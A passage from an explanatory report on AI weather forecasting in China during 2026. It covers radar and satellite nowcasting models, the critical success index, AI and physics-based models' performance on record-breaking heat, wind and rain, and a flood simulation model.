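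The failures call for the same caution. Google's models have some of the best average scores, but FNV3 was one of the models that wrongly forecast that Dolphin would go to Korea. Even if an AI model beats a physics-based one on 90% of storms, the chance that each does better on one of two storms is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. If the AI model does better on 68% of storms, the chance is about 44%. AI doing better on Bavi and physics doing better on Dolphin is therefore compatible with almost any view of which is more reliable.

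Techwind could make its claim much stronger by publishing every FengWu forecast for every typhoon of 2026, with the errors at fixed lead times, alongside those of AIFS and ECMWF's physics-based model for the same storms. It presumably already has this data. For Dolphin, the runs just before and after the successful one would show whether FengWu's forecasts consistently pointed to Zhejiang by 4 August or did so only briefly.

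## Warning of heavy rain and thunderstorms hours ahead

Forecasters use nowcasting to predict which districts will get the heaviest hour of rain, which even a perfect forecast of Dolphin's track would not have shown. Nowcasting predicts the weather for the next few minutes to hours, mainly from radar and satellite images.

### Why global models miss a cloudburst

If 100 mm of rain falls in an hour on an area of 5 by 5 km and none falls around it, the average over a 28 km grid box, which covers 784 km², is 100 × 25 / 784, or about 3 mm. That is too little to prompt a warning. A model that gives rain only as six-hour totals, as FuXi does, also cannot show which hour the rain fell in.

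A finer grid helps only up to a point. When Chen Shiqi, an engineer at Shanghai's weather bureau, started there as a forecaster in 2018, global models had a grid spacing of 5 to 10 km and mostly gave one forecast for every three hours. He recalled in 新民晚报's *有望将强对流预警提前45分钟* (2025) that the rain sometimes fell before the forecast came out, or fell somewhere other than predicted. One such storm briefly stopped the city's metro.

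Some physics-based models now update much more often. *Nowcast3D for effective precipitation nowcasting* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025) points out that they still need time to take in new observations, compute the forecast and send it out, and that their starting state is uncertain at the scale of a few kilometres. A single thunderstorm often lasts less than an hour, so it can form and die out before the forecast that should have included it reaches users.

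### From radar images to a warning

Nowcasting skips most of this. It starts from a picture of the rain itself:

1. A radar sends out microwave pulses and measures how strongly raindrops reflect them. One scan of the sky gives one image, typically every six minutes.
2. A program compares the last few images to find out how the echoes are moving. If a storm has moved 3 km in six minutes, its speed is 30 km/h.
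3. The program generates the images that the radar should produce over the next hour or more.
4. It flags every place where the predicted echo exceeds a danger threshold.
5. A forecaster checks the flagged places against other data and decides whether to issue a warning.

Meteorologists give the strength of an echo in dBZ, a logarithmic scale. A common conversion for thunderstorms is

Z = 300 × R^1.4, with dBZ = 10 × log₁₀ Z

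where R is the rainfall rate in millimetres per hour. An echo of 40 dBZ then means about 12 mm an hour, and 50 dBZ about 63 mm. The 106.2 mm that fell on Shitang in one hour in July corresponds to about 53 dBZ. Researchers often test their models at 40 dBZ, so a good score there says little about rain as extreme as Shitang's.

The models differ mainly in step 3. The oldest method, extrapolation, moves the existing radar echoes along at their present speed. It works well for the first few minutes, but it cannot predict that a storm will grow, weaken or appear. Neural networks can learn such changes from radar archives, though the early ones produced blurred forecasts for the reasons explained above. In *Skilful precipitation nowcasting using deep generative models of radar*, Ravuri, Lenc and colleagues (2021) at Google DeepMind and the British weather service presented a network that generates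 several sharp, plausible forecasts instead of one average. As with an ensemble, the share of these forecasts that puts heavy rain over a district gives the estimated risk there.

Heavy rain is also rare in the training data, so a network can have a low average error even if it forecasts heavy rain poorly. Developers can give heavy rain more weight in the loss, which improved forecasts 10 to 60 minutes ahead in research reviewed in *Deep learning techniques for extreme rainfall prediction*. *PA-Net* (2026) instead assigns more of the network's capacity to places where the rain is heavier.

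### The critical success index

The usual score for flagged places is the critical success index (CSI), which is the same as the threat score used for Fengqing's rain forecasts:

CSI = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

A hit is a flagged place where the event happened, a miss is an unflagged place where it happened, and a false alarm is a flagged place where it did not. With 30 hits, 20 misses and 50 false alarms, the CSI is 30 / (30 + 20 + 50) = 0.30. The model flagged 30 of the 50 events, or 60%, but 50 of its 80 alarms were false.

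The formula leaves out the places where the model correctly predicted no heavy rain, because there are so many that they would dominate the score. If heavy rain falls on 50 of 10,000 grid squares, a model that never predicts any is right for 99.5% of the squares, but its CSI is 0.

Whether a CSI of 0.30 is good depends on how common heavy rain is. If a fraction p of places has heavy rain, and a forecast flags the same fraction at random, its CSI is about p / (2 − p). When p is 1%, random guessing gets 0.005, so 0.30 shows considerable skill. When p is 50%, random guessing gets 0.33, so 0.30 is worse than guessing.

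The CSI also drops sharply when a forecast puts a storm slightly in the wrong place. If a storm covers ten squares in a row and the forecast puts it five squares too far along the row, there are five hits, five misses and five false alarms, which gives a CSI of 0.33. If the forecast is ten squares off, the CSI is 0, the same as for a forecast of no storm. Researchers therefore often count a hit if the event occurs nearby, or score the forecast on larger squares. Both methods raise the CSI, so scores from different tests are seldom comparable.

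Skill falls quickly with lead time. *ForeSay* (2026) describes a model that uses five radar images to predict the next 20, at six-minute intervals, and tests it on Shanghai data. At 40 dBZ, its CSI fell from 0.756 for the first predicted image to 0.167 for the last, two hours ahead. If misses and false alarms were equally common, the model would have caught about 86% of the dangerous echoes in the first image and 29% in the last. The best rival model scored 0.728 and 0.158, so the choice between good models matters far less than the lead time.

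### Fenglei, Yushi and Tianjin's model

Chinese weather services use several AI nowcasting models:

| Model | Developers | Input | Grid spacing | Range | Introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenglei | Tsinghua University and the National Meteorological Center | Radar images | – | 3 hours | June 2024 |
| Yushi | Shanghai's weather bureau, Shanghai AI Laboratory and others | Three-dimensional radar data | 1 km | – | March 2025 |
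| Tianjin's model | Tianjin's weather bureau, the CMA and Renmin University | Three-dimensional radar data | 1 km | 3 hours | Summer 2026 |
| Fengyun-4 model | The CMA's satellite centre and three universities or institutes | Infrared satellite images | 4 km | 4 hours | October 2026 |

Fenglei is the working version of NowcastNet, a research model that first moves the radar echoes using a simplified physical rule and then adds detail with a generative network. It belongs to a series launched on 18 June 2024 (CMA, 2025). 毕 and 代 (2025), in *人工智能在气象预报中的突破性进展与科学价值*, report that it extended forecasts of severe thunderstorms from one hour to three and that it handles storm growth and decay much better than linear extrapolation. 代 works at the National Meteorological Center, which helped to build the model. The three-hour figure is how far ahead Fenglei forecasts and does not show how often its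 forecasts for the third hour are right.

For Shanghai's Yushi, the published result is a warning time. According to CCTV, it refined the grid for the city's thunderstorm warnings from 3 km to 1 km, and rainstorm warnings now come 45 minutes ahead instead of 30. Each old square has become nine new ones, enough to tell one neighbourhood from the next. The extra 15 minutes are the time in which a storm moving at 30 km/h covers 7.5 km. (Meteorological Technology International's *China Meteorological Administration unveils two AI meteorological models* has warnings advancing "by 15 to 45 minutes", which probably mixes up the gain and the total.)

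Yushi's training uses three-dimensional radar data and the vertical speed of the air, which shows where a cloud is still growing. That is a sensible choice, but the result is hard to judge without knowing how many false alarms there were, because a bureau can always warn earlier by acting on weaker evidence, and some of the extra warnings will be false. A lead of 45 minutes is also not unusually long. People's Daily's *这两个天气预报数据里，有岁月静好的“密码”* (2026) gives a national average of 48 minutes for severe thunderstorm warnings in 2025, ten minutes more than in 2016–2020. The national figure covers wind and hail as well as rain, so the two are not directly comparable.

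Tianjin's model is better documented. 苏 (2026) reports in *天津AI短临大模型，汛期正式上岗！* that the developers trained it on three years of radar data from the city and its surroundings. It produces a new forecast of radar echoes and winds every six minutes. Nowcast3D, which Chen and colleagues describe, is very probably the research version of Tianjin's model, because it has the same grid spacing and range, also forecasts winds, and shares two of the Tianjin model's three developers.

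Nowcast3D divides the change in an echo into three parts:

new echo = echo carried in by the wind + effect of spreading + growth or decay

Suppose the wind carries an echo of 38 dBZ into a square. Spreading lowers it by 1 dBZ, and the network estimates that the storm's strengthening adds 5 dBZ. The forecast is then 42 dBZ, above a 40 dBZ threshold. Extrapolation would have forecast 38 dBZ, too low to flag the square. A diffusion model, the kind of network that adds detail in Shanghai's ISTM, then produces an ensemble of sharper forecasts around this first one.

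The calculation runs at many heights, whereas most earlier models, including NowcastNet, use a flat map of the strongest echo above each point. Such a map cannot show whether rain is about to reach the ground or is still high in the cloud, and it can show only one direction of movement for a storm whose top and bottom may be moving differently.

Chen and colleagues tested Nowcast3D on the storm that hit Beijing on 28 July 2025, during heavy rains that reportedly killed 32 people. Two storm cells merged into a V shape whose arms moved differently. Extrapolation kept the echoes sharp but placed them increasingly far from their true position, and a purely data-driven network quickly lost the heavy rain. NowcastNet kept the intensity but made large position errors and missed how the dangerous eastern cell developed. Nowcast3D followed that cell for three hours and had the highest CSI throughout.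 However, this test used a 4 km grid, not the 1 km grid of the city version.

One storm chosen by the developers is weak evidence. In a stronger test, 160 meteorologists from 30 provinces and municipalities judged forecasts without knowing which model had made them. They preferred Nowcast3D in 57% of the assessments and the runner-up in 27%. Meteorologists can recognise a realistic storm even if it is slightly out of place, an error that lowers a forecast's CSI, but a forecast can also look realistic and be wrong.

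By the end of July 2026, Tianjin's forecasters had used the model in 25 episodes of severe weather. On 16 April it detected new storm cells in two districts early, and the city issued a yellow lightning warning. On 10 July, as Bavi approached the mainland, the observatory had Jizhou district raise its rainstorm warning from orange to red, the highest level, at 10:38 a.m. Stations there later recorded more than 250 mm of rain in 42 instances. The model informed a good decision in Jizhou, but the forecasters also used other observations and held several rounds of consultation, so they might have made the same decision without it.

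The developers of Fenglei, Yushi and Tianjin's model have not published scores for the same storms. The CMA may fill this gap. In April 2026 it launched a programme to compare AI forecasting models under one set of tests for all time scales, according to WMO's *The 2nd AI Meteorological Forecasting Model Demonstration Program of CMA launched* (2026).

### Storms that have not formed yet

All three radar models have trouble predicting storms that have not yet formed. If the last images show no echo over a district, the models have nothing there to project forward. Radar barely detects the causes of new storms, such as humid air near the ground or two winds meeting, so *PA-Net* adds data on the wider atmosphere. The problem grows with lead time. If most storm cells last less than an hour, many of those that will matter in two hours have yet to form.

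More radars can narrow the gap by detecting new storms sooner. China had 842 weather radars by the end of 2025, but a distant radar misses rain that forms low in the sky, because its beam points slightly upwards and the Earth curves away below it. At an angle of half a degree, the beam is about 1.5 km up when it is 100 km away and about 4 km up at 200 km. Mountains block the beam altogether.

Nanyang, a city in Henan with mountains on three sides, has this problem. When Dolphin's rain reached it in August 2026, its weather bureau had four new X-band phased-array radars working with a larger S-band one, according to Global Times' *Chinese cities turn to AI forecasts, smart radar networks* (2026). The two types complement each other:

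- X-band radars use waves about 3 cm long. They are small and show fine detail nearby, but heavy rain absorbs much of their signal, so one storm can hide another behind it. Several radars looking from different sides reduce this problem.
- S-band radars use waves about 10 cm long, which pass through heavy rain and reach much further.

A phased-array radar steers its beam electronically instead of turning a dish, so it can scan the sky in about a minute. If a storm doubles in strength in five minutes, an older radar might capture only one image of it in that time, while a phased-array radar would capture five. The Nanyang radars are also dual-polarisation, meaning they send both horizontally and vertically polarised waves. Large raindrops are flattened, so comparing the two echoes gives a better estimate of the rain and helps distinguish it from hail. The bureau checks the result against video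 from underpasses, tunnels, river embankments and mountain villages.

Global Times gives no warning times from before and after the installation, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Even the best radar network can detect only drops large enough to reflect its pulses, and a young cloud has few of them.

### Four hours ahead from Fengyun-4

Satellites can detect a cloud before it produces rain. An infrared sensor measures the temperature of cloud tops, and air gets colder with height by about 6.5 °C per kilometre, so a cloud top that rises 4 km cools by about 26 °C. *MAGPIE-Net* (2026) cites research on southern China in which a Japanese satellite detected local storms about 30 minutes to an hour before radar did.

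The CMA released a model based on this idea on 29 October 2026. It uses the last two hours of images from the Fengyun-4 weather satellite to predict cloud for the next four hours. Global Times' *China unveils AI models to assist Fengyun meteorological satellites* (2026) reports that the model separates the movement of large cloud systems from the formation and decay of small ones. China Daily's *AI models for extreme weather forecasts built* (2026) traces the model to a 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* by researchers in Hong Kong, Shenzhen and Guangzhou with the CMA's satellite centre.

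A diffusion model first uses the recent images to generate a plausible sequence of 16 infrared images, one for every 15 minutes. A second network then marks the thunderclouds in each image, according to Meteorological Technology International. The forecast covers about 20 million km², including seas and mountains that no radar reaches.

The preprint *Four-hour thunderstorm nowcasting using deep diffusion models of satellite* (2024) argues that existing methods give too little lead time and cover too small an area for disaster response. The researchers trained their model on images from 2018 to 2021 and tested it on May to August of 2022 and 2023. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) reports that the model was 3 to 16% more accurate than existing systems two to four hours ahead, and 8.26% more accurate on average. If these are relative gains in the critical success index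 (CSI), the average gain would raise a score of, say, 0.30 to about 0.325. That is useful, but a model scoring 0.325 would still make many mistakes.

The improvement of over 15% that the university highlights applies to squares 48 km wide. Each square covers about 2,300 km², more than a third of Shanghai. If a forecast gets a storm's speed wrong by 5 km/h, the predicted position will be off by 20 km after four hours. That is often enough to put the storm in the wrong district, even though it is still in the same square.

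HKUST also shows results for one storm near Beijing on 29 July 2023. NowcastNet and extrapolation failed to forecast it four hours ahead, while the new model did better. Four hours is a hard test for NowcastNet, because its operational version, Fenglei, forecasts only three hours ahead. Outside China, researchers at the Center for Western Weather and Water Extremes (CW3E) in California built a similar diffusion model that predicts six hours of infrared images from a European satellite. Their work supports the general approach but does not test the Chinese model.

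A correct cloud forecast can still be wrong about the rain, because high cloud spreads far from the storm that produced it. *MAGPIE-Net* notes that, over China, the area of cold cloud often differs substantially from the area of rain beneath it. The satellite model is therefore best suited to showing forecasters which region to watch, so that they can follow the storm on radar once the rain begins. Its forecasts extend to four hours, but this maximum range is not comparable with the 48 minutes by which actual warnings precede severe weather.

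### A typhoon report every 15 minutes

On the same day, the CMA released a second model, which describes typhoons in words. Every 15 minutes it analyses Fengyun cloud images and more than 20 other satellite products, and within 27 seconds it writes a report on the storm's position, strength, temperature structure, wind, rain and likely development. According to Xinhua, the system includes a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Forecasters used it in September on Typhoon Surigae. It identified the storm automatically and analysed its strength, the extent of its winds and its rain.

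Language models sometimes write fluent statements that are false, a serious risk when a forecaster has only minutes to read them. The developers guard against this by displaying the satellite data and images behind each conclusion. The forecaster can look for the eye where the report places the storm's centre, and any heavy rain it describes on the northern side should appear in the satellite rain data. Han Bowei, an engineer at the satellite centre, told China Daily that all the conclusions rest on satellite observations and that forecasters can verify them.

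Satellite images can confirm a report's description of what the typhoon is doing now, but not its forecast. Satellite estimates of wind speed may also be wrong. Forecasters can test the forecasts and wind speeds only by keeping the reports and comparing them later with the storm's recorded track and strength.

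## How the models handle record-breaking weather

In the summer of 2026, daily rainfall broke all-time records at 44 national weather stations in China. Because these were records, no AI model's training data included an equally wet day at any of those stations, so the models had to forecast the rain from weaker examples at the same place or from similar storms elsewhere. Record rainfall is less of a problem for physics-based models because the equations of motion still hold, although meteorologists tuned these models' approximate formulas for clouds to past weather.

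### Why a network may forecast too little

*Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three causes of error, because each probably needs a different remedy.

The most obvious reason AI models struggle with record-breaking weather is that they have few examples to learn from. Training minimises the average error, which rare extremes hardly affect. If a network's forecasts are off by 1 °C on 9,999 days and by 10 °C on one extreme day, halving the error on the extreme day lowers the average by 0.0005 °C. Reducing the error on every ordinary day by 0.1% lowers it by about 0.001 °C, so training favours the ordinary days.

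The blurring described earlier also weakens extremes, and neural networks add to it because they learn large patterns more easily than small ones. Even a network trained on many cloudbursts may underestimate the intensity of the next one.

Extrapolation, which means forecasting something stronger than any training example, is a separate difficulty. Suppose a network has learned how much water vapour saturated air holds at temperatures up to 30 °C, and is then given air at 35 °C. Under the physical law, saturated air holds 7% more vapour for each degree, so it holds about 40% more at 35 °C than at 30 °C (1.07⁵ ≈ 1.40). A network that continues in a straight line from 30 °C predicts about 34% more, and one that levels off predicts no increase. The three curves can agree up to 30 °C, so the training data do not show which one is right.

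### The test on heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, published in Science Advances, tested the models on unprecedented weather. For every grid point on land outside Antarctica, and for each calendar month, they found the highest temperature in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. A later temperature x at place s and time t was a heat record if

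x(s, t) > highest value at s in that calendar month, 1979–2017

The team defined cold records and records for wind at 10 metres in the same way. The test years were 2018 and 2020, and 2020 alone had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Many were harmless, since a mild January day can break January's heat record. One heatwave can also produce thousands of records at neighbouring grid points, so there were far fewer separate events than records. The models' ranking hardly changed when the team kept only the largest record at each point in each month.

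The team compared Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and FuXi with ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had smaller temperature errors than ECMWF at most lead times, and all three AI models had smaller wind errors at nearly all lead times. But ECMWF's forecast was more accurate for record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest in the first few days, when authorities decide on evacuations, and shrank after day five.

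The AI forecasts were generally too cool in record heat and too warm in record cold. Two days ahead, their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the record was broken, as if the forecasts had a soft limit near each place's old record. ECMWF's error was nearly constant for cold records, whatever the margin, and it underestimated record heat and wind only slightly. The AI models also predicted too few records overall and tended to miss the same ones. If Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and FuXi all predict an unremarkable day, their agreement is therefore less reassuring than agreement among three independent forecasts.

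### Is extrapolation to blame?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation, but two replies from October 2026 dispute this. Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and FuXi each give a single forecast, and training pulls it towards the middle of the range of possible outcomes. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, point out that even a perfect forecast of the average will be too low on days that researchers select because the weather turned out extreme.

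To see why, suppose that the day's departure from normal has a predictable part that typically varies by 4 °C and an unpredictable part that varies by 2 °C, both following bell curves. The best single forecast is the predictable part. On days that turn out 10 °C above normal, this forecast averages

10 × 4² / (4² + 2²) = 8 °C

so it is 2 °C too low. On days 15 °C above normal it averages 12 °C, which is 3 °C too low. The error grows in a straight line with the size of the event, as it did for the AI models, although this forecast is the best possible. Choosing the hottest days also chooses the days on which chance added heat.

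However, this does not explain why ECMWF's forecast did better. An ideal physics-based run would have the same predictable part plus its own unpredictable part, unrelated to the real weather's, so on the same days it would also average 8 °C, with more scatter.

The choice of reference data may partly explain the AI models' weaker results. In the main test, Zhang and colleagues took the record-breaking values from ERA5 and scored the AI models against ERA5, but scored ECMWF's forecast against ECMWF's own analysis. Some of those values partly reflect errors in ERA5, which count only against the AI models. The team therefore repeated the test with the live-use versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, using ECMWF's analysis for everything. The physics-based forecast still scored better, even though GraphCast's developers had trained that version on ECMWF analyses from the test year. However,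 Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined forecasts for 2020 and found that changing only the reference could reverse the ranking.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a test that is harder to dismiss. They applied the same upward or downward adjustment to all of a model's forecasts, then counted how many records it predicted and how many of its record forecasts came true. If a model's only fault is that its peaks are too weak, raising its forecasts should fix it. ECMWF's forecast still gave fewer false alarms than the AI models at the same share of records predicted. However, Van Velthoven and colleagues cite research by Biegert and others, who corrected all the forecasts statistically and found that the AI models' forecasts often contained more information about extremes than ECMWF's. Whatever the cause, the raw forecasts of these three models are likely to underestimate records.

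### Newer models and record heat

Comparing ensembles with ensembles avoids part of this dispute. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two Google systems, WeatherNext 2 (also called FGN) and WeatherGen (the operational version of GenCast), with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on land temperatures in 2022. Its main measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if a record is broken, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. A 30% forecast scores 0.49 if the record is broken and 0.09 if it is not.

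Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's average score for record heat was 24% better than that of ECMWF's ensemble, and WeatherGen's was 21% better. WeatherNext 2's advantage was largest in Asia. Every member of ECMWF's ensemble was too cool in 39 to 45% of the records, depending on lead time, compared with 9 to 21% for the AI ensembles. A simple statistical correction cut ECMWF's share to between 9 and 16%, so much of this gap was a bias that weather services can already remove. The corrected ensemble's Brier score was still worse than the AI ensembles' scores.

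The results were less impressive when checked against measurements from 5,778 weather stations. For about half of the heat records, every member of the AI ensembles forecast too low a temperature. Every member of ECMWF's ensemble did so for 62 to 63% of them. Some of these misses are unavoidable, because a station can be hotter than the average for its 28 km grid box.

Here too, the results depended on the reference dataset. ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records for 2022 and ECMWF's analysis contains 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. When forecasts were measured against ERA5, the two AI ensembles lost much of their advantage, and ECMWF's ensemble was better at some hours of the day.

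Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with ECMWF's. The AI ensembles did better on heat and cold records at almost every lead time, even for records broken by large margins. For wind, their advantage faded as the margin grew. The grid spacing was 1.5 degrees, or about 167 km at the equator, so the comparison provides little evidence about a typhoon's strongest winds.

These results support a reply from Leonardo Olivetti of Uppsala University, who said in April that the three models in the Science Advances study were an "older generation" (Tandon, 2026, *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*). By June, the study's lead researchers were testing newer ensembles, which they suspected would have similar limits (Dumé, 2026, *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events*). The October results count against that suspicion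 for heat. But neither reply included a test of a Chinese ensemble, so Fengqing-ENS has not yet been tested in the same way.

Good average skill can also help with extremes. Chalumeau and colleagues found that Google's two ensembles in live use improved on ECMWF's by a larger percentage around tropical cyclones than over the whole globe. They were also better at placing the strongest winds, although they underestimated their speed. Forecasters can correct for a model that consistently underestimates storms, but they have no simple correction for a storm forecast in the wrong place.

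### Dubai's rain and learning from other regions

In April 2024, a storm flooded Dubai. It dropped an average of 60 mm of rain in 12 hours over a 100 by 100 km square around the city, where the maximum in the training data was 33 mm. Sun and colleagues call such an event a "gray swan", meaning it is physically possible but missing from the training data.

Five days ahead, GraphCast predicted a peak of 55 mm, and even eight days ahead it predicted about 41 mm. FuXi predicted only about 25 mm five days ahead, less than the old maximum. One day ahead it predicted 44 mm. FuXi could therefore exceed the local maximum, so the researchers blame most of its weak five-day forecast on blurring and not on the event's rarity. (ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the storm fairly accurately.)

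Sun and colleagues propose that GraphCast succeeded by learning from storms in other regions and applying what it learned to Dubai, which they call translocation. This is a simpler explanation than extrapolation, because the training data contained many storms of the same type, with as much rain or more, elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere.

Researchers calculated how GraphCast's rain forecast for Dubai would change if each input value were slightly different. In a single six-hour step, the forecast responded to conditions from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific, much further than wind could carry air in that time. This is only indirect evidence that GraphCast learned from distant storms, because a model can use distant weather in a forecast without having learned from storms there.

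An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers is more convincing. They retrained another AI model, FourCastNet, on data without tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the three strongest classes on the American scale. The retrained model could not forecast Category 5 storms. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean, the model still had some skill in that ocean, apparently because it had learned from storms in the other.

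AI models can learn only so much from storms in other regions. Sun and colleagues tested GraphCast on five storms of the same type as Dubai's, each with at least about 90 mm of rain in 12 hours. The training data included similar storms with up to 126 mm, so GraphCast did not need to extrapolate. Yet its five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm.

For China, this suggests that local records are easier to forecast than global ones. In July 2026, Qianxi in Hebei had a local record of 315.3 mm of rain in a day, but the wettest places in Guangxi had much more that month. A model might apply what it learned from storms in the south to the north if the storms work in a similar way. Rain heavier than any in the training data, from any region, would be much harder to forecast.

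### Tests on extreme rain

Zhang and colleagues left rain out of their study because ERA5's rainfall data has large regional biases. In *Evaluating AI Weather Models for Crisis Detection*, a talk from Tsinghua University, Huang (2026) compared GraphCast, FuXi and ECMWF's AIFS with GFS, the American global physics-based model, on four disasters from 2024. The table shows the highest six-hour rainfall in each forecast made three days ahead, as a share of the highest observed.

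| Event | GFS (physics-based) | Best AI model | Worst AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates and Oman | 80% | 13% | 7% |
| Tanzania, tropical cyclone | 99% | 25% | 9% |
| Nepal, monsoon rain in mountains | 99% | 32% | 1% |
| England and Wales, winter storms | 97% | 89% | 58% |

The AI models did best on the broad winter storms and worst on concentrated rain, which is consistent with blurring being a large part of the problem. The measure ignores location, so GFS could score well even if it put the right amount of rain in the wrong place. All the models also started from GFS data, which probably favoured GFS, and four events are too few to rank the models.

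The tests behind the first row of the table and GraphCast's success in Dubai measured different things, which is why their results seem to conflict. Sun and colleagues averaged the rain over a large square and checked it against ERA5. Huang used the highest single value in the area and checked it against satellite estimates adjusted to rain gauges. A model can get the regional average nearly right but miss most of the local peak, which may be what floods an underpass.

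*Evaluating extreme precipitation forecasts* (Loveday and Hertneky, 2025) uses a much larger sample of 973 forecasts from January 2022 to August 2024. It compares GraphCast with HRRR, a physics-based model with a 3 km grid, using rain gauges across the United States. Its score focuses on six-hour totals above a threshold that ERA5's rainfall exceeds 1% of the time at each site.

In a point-by-point comparison, GraphCast scored better than HRRR at every lead time up to two days, because the score heavily penalises HRRR's sharp storms when they are slightly misplaced. When the comparison instead used all the forecast values in an area of similar size around each gauge, HRRR was better at short lead times but not at longer ones. GraphCast predicted heavy rain far too rarely. Averaging HRRR's rain over an area about the size of GraphCast's grid box removed only part of the difference, so GraphCast's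 coarse grid was not the only cause.

*MAUSAM* (2025) found that all the AI models it tested on the 2022 South Asian monsoon predicted too few days with more than 50 mm of rain and too much light or moderate rain. *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2025) tested three AI models on Pakistan's extreme rain and southern China's heatwave in August 2022. The models became worse at distinguishing extreme days from others as the threshold for an extreme day rose, and some were much better than others at predicting rain.

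### Training for extremes

Developers can address blurring with diffusion models or different loss functions, and they can give rare events more weight. For events missing from the archive, Zhang and colleagues suggest adding simulated weather from physics-based climate models, which can produce many physically plausible extremes.

*Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) describes a program that repeatedly makes small changes to a real storm's starting state until a weather model turns it into a more extreme one. The method resembles FuXi-CNOPs, which searches for the errors that grow fastest. Starting from Hurricane Fiona of 2022, which moved north over the Atlantic, the program produced a storm that turned west towards the United States, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. Hakim and Agrawal propose such storms as training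 data, among other uses, but a network trained on them could also learn the errors of the model that produced them.

### Extreme rain three days ahead

Zhang Fanghua, chief forecaster at China's National Meteorological Center, said at a press event on 13 October 2026 that her team's AI can forecast three days ahead whether more than 50, 80 or even 100 mm of rain will fall in an hour. According to her account, reported in 红星新闻's *中央气象台首席预报员张芳华：可提前3天预报是否出现极端强降水* (2026), the team reviewed decades of extreme rain case by case, trained the AI on those cases, and then "taught" it the forecasters' own experience.

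The report gives no score or false-alarm rate, and does not specify the area that a forecast covers. The area matters enormously. Suppose a province has 100 counties, each with a 1% chance of such rain on a summer day, and that the chances are independent. The chance of such rain somewhere in the province is then

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

A forecast of record-breaking weather for the province every day would be right 63% of the time without any skill, while a forecast that named a county at random would be right 1% of the time.

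Even a skilful forecast for single counties could produce many false alarms. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 forecasts, each for one county on one day, and extreme rain falls in 100 of those cases. If the AI predicts 60 of the 100 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900, it produces 495 false alarms. The team could truthfully say that its AI predicts most extreme rain three days ahead, but only 60 of its 555 alerts, or 11%, would be correct. Its critical success index would be 60 / (60 + 40 + 495), or about 0.10.

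AI could plausibly estimate a region's risk of extreme rain three days ahead, because models can often predict the moist winds and slow-moving weather systems that make such rain likely. An estimate for a single district is much less plausible, since even radar-based forecasts lose skill rapidly within two hours. Rain of 100 mm an hour is also so rare that even several decades of records contain few examples for the AI to learn from.

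The center could settle the question by publishing all its forecasts from the summer of 2026, with separate scores for 50, 80 and 100 mm and a fixed area size. The scores should cover only storms the team did not use in training. The 106.2 mm that fell in an hour at Shitang on 6 July would be a good first case, since a three-day forecast would have had to flag it on 3 July, the day Maysak made landfall on Hainan.

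### Missed storms and false alarms

A missed storm can kill people, while a false alarm wastes money and loses some public trust. A regional forecast with an 11% chance of being right may still justify calling in extra staff or checking pumps, because these steps are cheap, but it is much harder to justify moving a city's residents on the same evidence. Under the rule from the section on ensembles, a measure is worth taking when the probability exceeds its cost divided by the loss it would prevent, so the threshold differs between measures.

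On 29 July 2023, China's National Meteorological Center issued its first red rainstorm warning since 2011, forecasting more than 600 mm of rain around Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei. Zhang Fanghua described the pressure of that decision in 长安街知事's *张芳华：我们顶着巨大压力，果断发布中央气象台时隔11年以来首个暴雨红色预警* (2026). Such a warning means closing schools and building sites and evacuating residents, at a cost she put in the hundreds of millions. She said the forecast proved correct. If a model had smoothed 600 mm down to 200 mm, her team would have had little reason to issue the warning.

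Huang therefore recommends using AI models to produce scenarios quickly and pick up early signals, but not relying on them alone to trigger local evacuations or tell people they are safe. An unjustified all-clear is probably more dangerous than a needless evacuation, because people have no reason to recheck a calm forecast.

Running an AI model alongside a physics-based model reduces this risk if they miss different storms. Suppose each of two models misses 40% of dangerous storms. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 16% of the storms, but if they miss exactly the same storms, the second model adds nothing. The AI models in the Science Advances study tended to miss the same records, so adding a physics-based model is likely to help more than adding another AI model of the same kind. Acting whenever either model predicts danger also means acting on the false alarms of both.

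Erich Fischer, one of the study's researchers, told Tandon that the results were a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly. The October results weaken his argument when it comes to heat, but much less when it comes to extreme rain and typhoon winds, which cause most of the damage in a season like China's in 2026. AI models also still depend on physics-based models for their training data.

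## The flood "super brain" and how it computes water depth

The "super brain" is GAST (GPU Accelerated Surface Water Flow and Transport Model), a program built by Hou Jingming's team at Xi'an University of Technology. 侯, 李 and colleagues (2018) presented it in *高效高精度水动力模型在洪水演进中的应用研究*, where they used it to reproduce a once-in-a-century flood in Morpeth, a town in northern England.

The core of GAST, the flood "super brain", is a hydrodynamic model, which computes the depth and speed of water over terrain from the equations of flow. It is not trained on past floods. The machine learning is in a separate program, a surrogate model that approximates GAST's results in far less time. *Rapid Forecasting Method for Flood Process* (Pan and Hou, 2026) lists the two as different methods and explains that the surrogate is needed because physics-based flood models are too slow for emergencies. According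 to Sun, the team also plans to use AI to correct forecasts with live measurements and past cases.

### From rain to a flood map

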